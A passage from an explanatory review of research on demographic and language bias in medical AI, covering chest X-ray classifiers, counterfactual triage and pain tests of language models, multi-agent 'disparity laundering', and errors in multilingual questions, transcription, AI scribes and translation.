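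| Racial gaps within one hospital | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

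When the researchers combined patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between the hospitals looked like a difference between races.

View and age explained less of the racial gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, view and age band, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant racial gap in false positive rate, and none had one in AUROC. This does not necessarily conflict with the resampling study, where the gap closed for "no finding" but persisted for pleural effusion, because Lotfinia and colleagues tested only individual findings.

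Age accounts for most of the insurance gap. People aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays from patients with Medicare but 28% of those from patients with Medicaid. Within hospitals, 59 models had a significant insurance gap in AUROC, but none did when the researchers also compared patients of similar age. Within hospitals, 64 models had significant AUROC gaps between age groups, so changing thresholds would not fully remove the age gaps.

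The racial gaps did not depend on the encoder. The researchers trained 22 more encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each racial group and some on reports with demographic terms removed, and added one with random weights. The median gap in false positive rate was about 9 to 10 points throughout, including with the random encoder.

The table also shows a weakness in the evidence on missed disease, the subject of the 2021 study. No racial gap in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital, though some estimated gaps were large. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false positive rates of 13% and 28% respectively. Gaps in sensitivity are harder to establish than gaps in false positive rates because far fewer images show a given finding than lack it.

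The AUROC result has a similar limit. In Boston the median gap was 0.06, and a gap usually had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. Lotfinia and colleagues say they have not shown that the groups' AUROCs are equal.

Many patients have several X-rays, and models tend to make the same errors on images of the same person. In one study, researchers shuffled race at random among patients. A test that treated every image as independent then found a "significant" gap in false positive rate 52% of the time, while a test that resampled whole patients did so 5% of the time, as it should. Studies that treat images as independent can therefore overstate how certain the gaps they find are.

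If a model detected race and subtracted 10 points from every Black patient's score, AUROC within each group would not change, but more ill Black patients would fall below the threshold. A real difference in prevalence could produce the same pattern, so a gap at the threshold does not show whether the model uses race.

### Erasing demographic information

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, intervened on the features of three encoders. They trained classifiers on these features, using 15,000 Stanford patients, and first measured how strongly the features encoded demographics. A simple classifier could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00, age group with 0.78 to 0.90, and race with 0.68 to 0.78.

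They then erased sex, race and age from the features of two of the encoders using LEACE, a method that alters features so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a given attribute. They retrained the classifiers and measured underdiagnosis as the 2021 study had. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models missed disease in each group than in its reference group (patients aged 60 to 80 for age, White patients for race).

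| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Removing the age information reduced the gap for patients under 40 by a statistically significant amount with both encoders, which is better evidence than a correlation that the models use this information. It does not make age a shortcut, because age does predict disease, and erasing the information lowered the overall AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. With BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 had 2.7 points less missed disease than the reference group before the erasure and 3.5 points more after it.

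For race, the result is inconclusive. The apparent improvement with BiomedCLIP could be due to chance, and the gap with RAD-DINO barely changed. But the erasure was incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still predict race from RAD-DINO's altered features with an AUROC of 0.67, and sex with 0.99. The remaining gap could therefore come from race information that LEACE left behind or from something unrelated to race. Each average also comes from only three runs of the experiment.

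### Explanations that researchers have not yet separated

Differences between hospitals explain the racial gaps in AUROC in the combined data, and age explains most of the insurance gap. Age and prevalence together explain most of the racial gap in the "no finding" label. The racial gaps for individual diseases remain even among patients of similar age at the same hospital with the same X-ray view. There are at least three possible reasons for lower scores in Black or Hispanic patients. Their disease may be milder when they have an X-ray, doctors may have recorded it less often in the training data, or the model may be using race as a shortcut.

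Better reference labels would help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could study patients who had a CT scan, which shows the chest in more detail, soon after their X-ray. If disease was milder in one group, radiologists reading the X-rays without knowing the patients' race should also miss more of it in that group. If errors in the training labels caused the gap, the model's scores would underestimate that group's risk when checked against the CT scans. If the model used race as a shortcut, weakening the model's encoding of race should narrow the gap among patients with equally severe disease. Hospitals order CT scans selectively, however, so even this sample could leave out the patients whom doctors overlook.

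## Testing language models by changing a patient's described identity

Researchers who compare groups on chest X-rays have to allow for age, hospital and severity, because real patients differ in many ways at once. With a written case, a tester can change the patient's stated race and keep every other word the same. If the output then changes consistently, the label caused the change. Tam and Chen ran this kind of counterfactual test on age by playing the same cases in young and old voices.

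### One case in several versions

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, gave language models a case in which a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest comes to an emergency department with a fever two days after a medical procedure. One version left out his race, and the others described him as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

The models had to answer in a fixed form so that the researchers could compare the answers. Each model gave an urgency level and chose whether to order tests or a scan, admit the patient, prescribe painkillers or make a mental health referral. The urgency level followed the Emergency Severity Index, a scale common in US emergency departments that runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (not urgent).

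A language model picks its words partly at random, so the tester runs each version many times. Suppose the White version gets level 3 in 14 of 20 runs and level 2 in the other 6, while the Black version gets level 3 in 8 runs and level 2 in 12. The averages are 2.7 and 2.4, so the model rated the Black version 0.3 of a level more urgent. With only 20 runs of each version, that gap could be due to chance, so the tester needs more runs. The tester also needs many cases, because even a reliable result would apply only to this patient.

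Testers usually report a flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers, or an average gap, which accounts for the direction of the change. Either can mislead on its own. If describing patients as homeless makes a model raise its urgency rating by one level in 15 of 100 cases and lower it by one level in 15 others, the average gap is zero even though 30 ratings changed. The flip rate is 30%, but it would also be 30% if all 30 ratings had fallen.

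In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time, such as a statement that the patient was uninsured, to 352 emergency cases involving children. They compared each answer with the answer to the same case without the phrase, and counted shifts towards more and less urgent care separately. Their prompt told the models to ignore such facts, but one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed the urgency level it assigned in 16% of comparisons. Further training on triage cases reduced this to 5%. Larger models and models built for medicine did not reliably change their answers less often.

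### Separating an effect from random variation

Bellibatlu (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran each prompt ten times over 16 invented cases and compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. The model's action differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions to escalate to intensive care and 17.9% for advice to be cautious with controlled drugs. If a model's action changed in 9% of cases when the patient's race was changed, random variation could therefore account for all of those changes.

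A flip rate no higher than this noise floor is not evidence of fairness either. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller in 50% of runs for the White version of a case and 40% for the Black version. Two runs, one of each version, disagree with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%

Two runs of the White version disagree 50% of the time and two runs of the Black version 48%, so the noise floor averages 49%. The 10-point difference in treatment rates raises the flip rate by only one point, to 50%. Bellibatlu shows that, for yes-or-no decisions in general, a real difference in rates raises the flip rate by the square of that difference (here 0.1², or 0.01).

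Counting how many flips go in each direction works much better. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would give the painkiller only to the White version in about 300 and only to the Black version in about 200. A split this uneven would very rarely happen by chance.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of sex differences in triage, illustrates both errors. Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from emergency records at a Boston hospital, changing only the patient's sex and an invented first name. In another test, they removed name, sex and age. The two copies in each pair should then be identical, so their flip rate roughly measures how often the model's answer changes by chance.

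| Model | Flip rate when sex and name change | Flip rate with name, sex and age removed | Flips that make the woman less urgent, per flip that makes the man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |

Nemotron looks the most biased by flip rate, but it flipped even more often when the two copies were identical, so most of its flips are probably noise. DeepSeek also flipped no more often than it did on identical copies, but it rated the woman less urgent in about 770 of its roughly 1,120 flips and the man less urgent in about 360. The ratio between these counts fell to 1.00 when the researchers removed name, sex and age.

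The shares of women and men that DeepSeek placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable, so group averages would not have flagged a problem. Testing one label at a time can also miss a gap, so Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked for bias across combinations of sex and race in emergency triage.

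### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Zack and co-authors published an influential early study of GPT-4 in 2024. According to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, they found that GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. The review also describes work that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy, so early results varied by task.

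In April 2025 Omar and co-authors published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). That is about six answers per model for each version of a case, which leaves little room for repeat runs, so the study's strength is its number of cases.

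*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for others. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed this pattern.

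The effect of a label can also depend on the decision. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but estimated that women needed less pain medication.

Zack and co-authors had also asked GPT-4 to invent patients with a given disease, as a teacher might when writing a case for students. In this reversal of the counterfactual test, the tester fixes the disease and observes which identity the model gives the patient. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering. For each of 18 conditions, they ran ten prompts 100 times each per model, producing 36,000 cases.

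The study measured misrepresentation as a group's share of the invented patients minus its share of real US patients. If 60% of invented HIV patients and 40% of real ones are Black, the figure is +20 percentage points.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median overrepresentation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Conditions with a racial misrepresentation above 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
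| Conditions with a sex misrepresentation above 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer models were worse on race but not on sex. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier publication, whose prompts, unlike the new ones, did not name the United States. Docking and colleagues argue that naming the country should have brought the newer models closer to US figures, which would make the comparison conservative. But they tested no current model without the reasoning step, so the study cannot show that reasoning caused the worse results on race. In 20 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, they did find the model choosing a patient's race because a disease was "more prevalent in" that group, without citing any figures.

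This suggests that a model may overrepresent a group because it always describes the patient it treats as typical, rather than because it is wrong about how common a disease is. If 40% of patients with a disease are Black, such a model could still feature a Black patient in all 100 of its cases. Each case would be plausible, but a student who read all 100 would wrongly conclude that only Black people get the disease. Docking and colleagues leave to future research whether the same tendency affects a model's diagnosis of real patients.

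*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of research on generated teaching cases, found some evidence that explicitly asking for inclusive cases makes them more diverse. Having a model prompt itself changed the mix of patients but did not make it match real disease rates.

### Teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the group will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether this also corrects bias, using 120 real emergency cases and five open models. Each team had five agents running the same model. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing one another's decisions. A final step combined the five decisions into one.

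The researchers compared four layouts: one where every agent saw all the others' answers, a ring where each saw only its two neighbours' answers, a chain where each saw only the previous agent's answer, and one where agents communicated through a central hub. They ran each of the 20 combinations of model and layout three times.

The bias was present before any discussion. Changing the patient's race from White to Black changed the urgency level in 6% to 11% of readings, depending on the model. Noise could cause that many changes, but they went mostly in one direction. Llama 3.3, for example, gave the Black version the more urgent level 99 times and the White version 11 times.

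After discussion, the Black version still received a more urgent rating on average in all 20 combinations. The table shows each model's average gap across the four layouts. A gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, about five in 100 cases were rated one level more urgent when the patient was described as Black.

| Model | Before discussion | Team decision | Team decision, agents told to correct their own bias |
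|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

For example, in one run all five agents assigned level 3 to the man with the fever when he was described as White. When he was described as Black, three agents initially assigned level 2 and two assigned level 3, but those two changed to level 2 after seeing the other agents' answers. Both teams ended in unanimous agreement, one level apart, and neither record contains an obvious error.

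Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering, because a biased decision ends up looking like a neutral consensus. In a repeat experiment with two of the models, agents also wrote down their reasons. The two versions got different final urgency levels in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race, so a reviewer who reads one patient's record at a time could not find the problem.

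The paper's claim that some layouts amplify bias is weaker. For every model, discussion did not narrow the gap in at least one layout, but chance would usually produce this with four layouts per model. The layouts cannot affect the agents' first answers, yet Mistral's gap in those answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across layouts, so random variation is large. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and layout, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. The evidence supports the conclusion that discussion did not remove the bias, but it does not support a ranking of layouts.

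Wang and colleagues also report that a difference in scans favouring men appeared during discussion in one hub team and disappeared by the final decision. They found it in ten cases they had selected because the answers had changed, so it needs confirmation.

Several remedies failed. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing the patient's race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the agents' urgency levels already reflected race. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Similarly, in *EQUITRIAGE*, an instruction to ignore demographics left DeepSeek's ratio almost unchanged, at 2.12.

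The researchers tried to reduce the gap by giving each of the five agents a different version of the patient, so that their discussion mixed the versions. When every agent saw all the others, the gap between the agents reading the Black and White versions shrank to between 6% and 33% of the ordinary team's gap. In the chain, it widened for three models. The comparison is slightly inexact because the new team's gap is between agents, while the ordinary team's gap is between two of its decisions.

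Removing race from the case before any agent read it necessarily eliminated the gap, with almost no effect on accuracy. This approach is simpler and seems preferable for triage. Wang and colleagues argue that their method would still help when other details reveal a patient's race, but they did not test that.

### A test that found almost no difference

Research on human doctors has found that minority patients receive less pain relief, and an earlier study found differences in treatment between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a counterfactual test of pain treatment on 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with reasoning on or off. They used six short cases and 50 cases written by a clinical expert, and presented each case with male and female patients of four races.

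In a pilot, when a case included the patient's own pain score, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. Those copied answers could not reveal bias in assessing pain, so the researchers replaced the scores with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the total number of tests. Six were significant when the correction was applied within single configurations, and all six favoured Black patients. Across the 50 expert cases, the largest difference in pain score was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Differences in how often an opioid was offered were less certain, and gaps of up to about 16 percentage points remained possible in those cases.

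This conflicts less with the triage results than it seems to. Young and Matthews treated a difference of less than 10 percentage points in opioid decisions as equivalent to none. The average triage gap of 0.044 levels is equivalent to moving about four patients in 100 by one level, which would pass a test with that margin. Both studies also found small shifts towards more care for Black patients.

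The choice of model affected recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. When the patients were White men, the share of answers to the expert cases that recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

### When a difference may be justified

Race or sex can be relevant to a patient's risk, as in the clinical formulas that use race. One of the six pain cases involved sickle cell disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Young and Matthews therefore repeated their first analysis without that case, and the conclusions did not change. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded from its comparison 22 cases with complaints tied to one sex, such as prostate problems.

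The test works best for decisions that the identity label should not affect once the other facts are given. Triage suits it well, because urgency depends mainly on how ill the patient is now. Diagnosis is harder, since a reasonable doctor may rank possible diseases differently for a man and a woman with the same symptoms. Social facts also matter for some decisions. Homelessness should not change the judgment of how ill a patient with a fever is, but it is a good reason to hesitate before sending that patient away to rest. A tester can ask clinicians in advance which labels should affect which decisions, and by how much.

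It is also unclear whether more urgent triage harms anyone. The models in the team study tended to assign less urgent levels than the hospital had, and Llama's teams did so in 53% of the 60 cases with a recorded hospital level. Rating Black patients as more urgent often brought them closer to the hospital's level, which suggests that the models underrated the White versions. But hospital records are imperfect labels. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study of matched cases in which African American patients received lower urgency scores and waited longer than White patients.

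Wang and colleagues reply that care should depend on what a patient needs, and that over-triage uses limited staff time and exposes patients to unnecessary tests. This argument is most convincing where patients queue, because seeing one person sooner delays another. Whether extra care is harmful also depends on the type of care. Few people would object to being seen sooner, but an LGBTQIA+ patient with a broken wrist may reasonably object to a psychiatric assessment. A counterfactual test can show that a label changed the decision, but determining which decision was better requires evidence on outcomes.

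### What short cases leave out

An identity label stands out more in a few lines of text than it would in a long hospital record. Such short text also omits much that a triage nurse sees, such as how hard a patient is breathing or whether the patient can walk. Young and Matthews therefore describe *EQUITRIAGE* as a test of assigning urgency from text, which is not the same as triage.

Researchers can apply the method to fuller records. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes swapping the sex in 50 real hospital notes and asking GPT-4o for possible diagnoses 100 times per note. Longer notes can introduce other cues, such as a doctor's dismissive wording, which the tester must keep the same or test separately. A triage study by Jarrett and co-authors, cited in the pain paper, checked decisions against patients'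 outcomes. It found harmful changes in priority when cases mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but none for race, language or insurance.

A model may also respond more carefully to an explicit label than to the subtler signs of identity in ordinary records. Young and Matthews tested this in the pain study by replacing race and sex with names. Models did not rate the pain of patients with Black or Hispanic names lower, but the results showed that one name can distort a test. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The average difference from the other, Todd Walsh, was 0.01 points. A study that used only Greg Baker would have reported a bias that probably had nothing to do with race.

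Names and labels can also interact. In *EQUITRIAGE*, changing only the word for the patient's sex made DeepSeek rate women as less urgent. The same change had no directional effect on Gemini-3-Flash, which rated women as less urgent only when the name changed too.

Dialect can also reveal identity. The pain paper cites research outside medicine in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. A clinician's summary removes the patient's dialect and spelling, so a hospital that lets patients type their own messages to a model would need to vary both in its tests. Switching to a different language introduces problems of translation and knowledge as well as identity.

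### How recent the tested models are

By the time studies of this kind are published, hospitals have often started to replace the models they tested. In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model to choose between patients with equal medical need. They published the study, *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, in late August 2026. The team study used open models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and the pain study's commercial models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

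The pain study also included Beam, an open model that Reflection AI released in October 2026. Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's when the case stated race and sex, but its ratings did not differ significantly when the case used names instead. As of early December 2026, no published clinical test of this kind appeared to cover GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4.

Even a current result may not apply to the system a hospital installs. Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma 3 model as a compressed copy on their own computer and as a fuller version through an online service. The online version recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often.

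## Patients who speak other languages

A tester can change a patient's stated race and leave the rest of the case as it was, but changing the language replaces every word. If the answer gets worse, the model may be weak in the new language, the translation may be poor, or the question may not suit the country where people speak that language.

Gaps between language groups can appear when software answers a patient's question, transcribes a consultation, or translates instructions or records. Each task produces different kinds of errors and needs its own test.

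### The same question in several languages

Researchers usually test a model's answers across languages by translating one set of medical questions into several languages and comparing the model's scores. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 items in English and eight other languages. Two medical experts checked every translation. For most items, the model chose from a fixed set of answers. The table shows how much accuracy 14 models lost on these items, on average, compared with English.

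| Language | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2 to 4 points |
| Thai, Japanese, Chinese | 6 to 7 points |
| Swahili | 15 points |
| Zulu | 29 points |

The gap depended heavily on the model. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, both had about 65% overall accuracy, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points respectively. Three models with extra medical training had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

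The remaining items asked for free-text answers, which another language model graded from 1 to 5 on completeness, safety and three other qualities. In English, 10% of answers scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. But the researchers checked this grader against medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese the grader and the experts barely agreed. So the scores in Swahili and Zulu, where the gap with English was widest, are the least certain.

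Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages and found that nearly all had pronounced gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. However, *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reported similar results across ten languages on 4,917 cases. That study built each case from a standard vocabulary of symptoms that already had translations. It included no languages with few digital texts, so the two results are compatible.

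*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. On one set of 1,134 questions, its answers contradicted the expert answer 3 times in English and 47 times in Hindi. The researchers also asked each question ten times and measured how similar the answers were. Depending on the measure, consistency was up to 9% lower in Spanish than in English, 28% lower in Chinese and 51% lower in Hindi. Consistent answers are not necessarily correct, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

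The best models have since improved much. In the *HealMed* test, GPT-5.4's free-text answers averaged 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with the most digital text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. With many smaller models, asking in English is still safer.

### The trap in translated questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 exam questions in English. When the exam is translated, the translator garbles six of those 80. For another four, the answer key names a drug or guideline that doctors don't use where the other language is spoken, so the model loses the mark for giving the correct local answer. Its score falls to 70, although its medical knowledge hasn't changed.

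Chen and colleagues measured the effect of translation errors by running each model on both the machine translation and a version corrected by experts. Correcting the translation changed scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. These averages ignore the direction of the change, so random variation inflates them. Each dataset has only about 100 questions, so five points is about five questions. The 29-point loss in Zulu was measured on the corrected version, so translation errors probably explain little of it.

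Yang and colleagues found significant gaps between English and most other languages, even well-resourced ones, when the questions were first written in English. When the questions were first written in Spanish, the gaps among well-resourced languages were notably smaller. English may lose part of its advantage when questions are translated into it, though a smaller set of Spanish questions would also yield fewer significant gaps.

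Even an expert translation of a medical test can have an answer key that is wrong for the country where it is used. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, where American and German-language guidelines use different tools to decide who needs treatment. The paper also describes a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. HealthBench, a widely used set of medical conversations with a marking scheme, penalised the chatbot's dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the US, and rejected breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law.

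Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States and found disagreement about whether answers should vary. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. A benchmark could at least separate questions with one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those that depend on national guidelines, but Bui and colleagues found none that does.

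Questions written by local clinicians don't depend on answers taken from another country's exams. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 15,000 questions from contributors in 16 African countries, with the exam questions coming from clinicians and medical trainees. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points lower on the expert exam questions than on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower. All the questions are in English, so translation can't explain the gap. It may reflect unfamiliar diseases and treatments, or the African questions may be harder. Oddly, the models did relatively well on questions that named African places.

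To separate the effect of language from the effect of local medicine, a tester needs questions about local medicine in both languages. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote 12 questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. Two Hausa speakers graded 128 answers against Nigerian guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a vague one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one, such as recommending chloroquine for malaria.

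Five small models of the kind a clinic can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model from Google scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. One of the small models often answered in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa.

Harm was harder to grade than correctness. The two graders agreed on whether an answer was harmful 83% of the time, but because most answers were harmless, they would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance. They differed mainly over gibberish replies to emergencies, which only one of them counted as harmful. Depending on whether those replies are counted, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, compared with 5% in English. The test also had a translation problem, because one Hausa question used a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy, which seems to have confused the models.

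### Transcribing a consultation

Testers compare the software's transcript with one that a person has made from the recording. The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

A patient might say, "I am not allergic to amoxicillin but I get rashes." Transcription software that drops "not" and writes "ampicillin" makes two errors in ten words, a word error rate of 20%. Dropping "but I" gives the same rate but would not mislead a doctor. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) notes that even a word error rate limited to medical terms counts "ampicillin" for "amoxicillin" as an ordinary substitution. The study also found much higher error rates for Nigerian-accented speech.

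*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on 162 recordings of real interviews at an Indian psychiatric hospital. The table shows three of the systems.

| System | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |

Sarvam, an Indian system, had a median error rate of 57% for patients' speech and 50% for doctors', though the doctors' figure comes from only seven people. The higher rate for patients matters because they are the ones describing the symptoms.

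The error rate was also higher for patients without a degree (43%) than for those with one (38%), but language explains part of the gap. The patient had a degree in two-thirds of the English interviews, about a quarter of the Hindi interviews and a fifth of the Kannada interviews. The gap was 5 points in Kannada and 2 in Hindi, while in English the error rate was slightly higher for patients with a degree.

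Many patients mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) tested five systems on everyday recordings in which people mixed English with one of 16 African languages or varieties. The best system had an average error rate of 36%, and none got below 24% in any language. Error rates may be even higher for clinical speech. *DASHA* (2026), a system for Hindi–English consultations, comes with a separate evaluation of the switched words, because an overall error rate can easily hide mistakes on them.

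Mistakes in the transcript can carry over into the note. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in the quality of AI summaries by patients' age, background or education. But quality was lower when patients switched languages during the visit, which comparing patients by background alone would have missed.

### AI notes when an interpreter makes a mistake

In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as patient, doctor and interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. One commercial scribe copied 11 of the errors into its notes, and another copied 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient, the first copied 8 and the second copied all 10. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's statement that he did not hear well, and one scribe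 wrote that there were "no other hearing problems".

But a doctor who speaks no Spanish and writes the note by hand would know only what the interpreter said, and so would probably copy nearly all ten. One scribe did better twice, recovering a child's wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash from the original Spanish. The study had no handwritten notes for comparison, and because it included only 20 errors, the first scribe's true rate could be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

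When an interpreter misstates what the doctor said, the patient can be misinformed even if the note is correct. In another visit, the doctor said to take Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote six. The researchers correctly counted this as an error that did not spread to the notes, but the patient would have gone home with the wrong instructions.

### Grading translations

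Researchers usually test written translations by having bilingual experts grade passages without knowing who or what translated them. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) split 34 real instruction sheets from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 passages. Professional translators graded an AI version and a professional version of each passage for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity of errors. The same grader scored both versions of a passage.

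Severity scores ran from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect), and scores of 1 to 3 counted as clinically important. Advice to check that a feeding tube is in the right place became advice about a "test tube", which scored 1. A warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which scored 2.

In Spanish, 7% of passages had a clinically important error, whether translated by AI or by professionals. The AI did far worse than professionals in Vietnamese (41% against 14%), Chinese (52% against 20%) and Somali (92% against 13%). The hospital used Microsoft's dedicated translation software rather than a language model, partly because staff feared that a language model would invent text.

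Newer tools may do better, but the results are hard to compare. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet translated 100 instruction sheets into Spanish accurately. *Beyond translation*, a review, cites a 2025 study in which more than 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, compared with about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate in Russian. The same translation will score higher per sentence than per 30-to-80-word passage, because a longer passage is more likely to contain an error.

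In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists correct 310 German reports that the software DeepL had translated into English. They concluded that such translations still need expert review.

### An interpreter, a relative or nothing

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested speech translation on 14 passages from what doctors had said in real consultations. The app and trained interpreters each translated the passages into six languages. Other translators, who had not seen the original, translated the results back into English, and a clinician judged whether the differences mattered. The app made clinically important errors in 33% of passages and the interpreters in 5%. The app's error rate was 14% in Spanish and Vietnamese and 43% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

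Translating back into English lets people who speak only English do the grading, but the second translator can add errors or hide existing ones. One researcher screened all the app's passages and another screened all the interpreters', so the gap could have widened if one was stricter, but it is too large for that to be the likely explanation.

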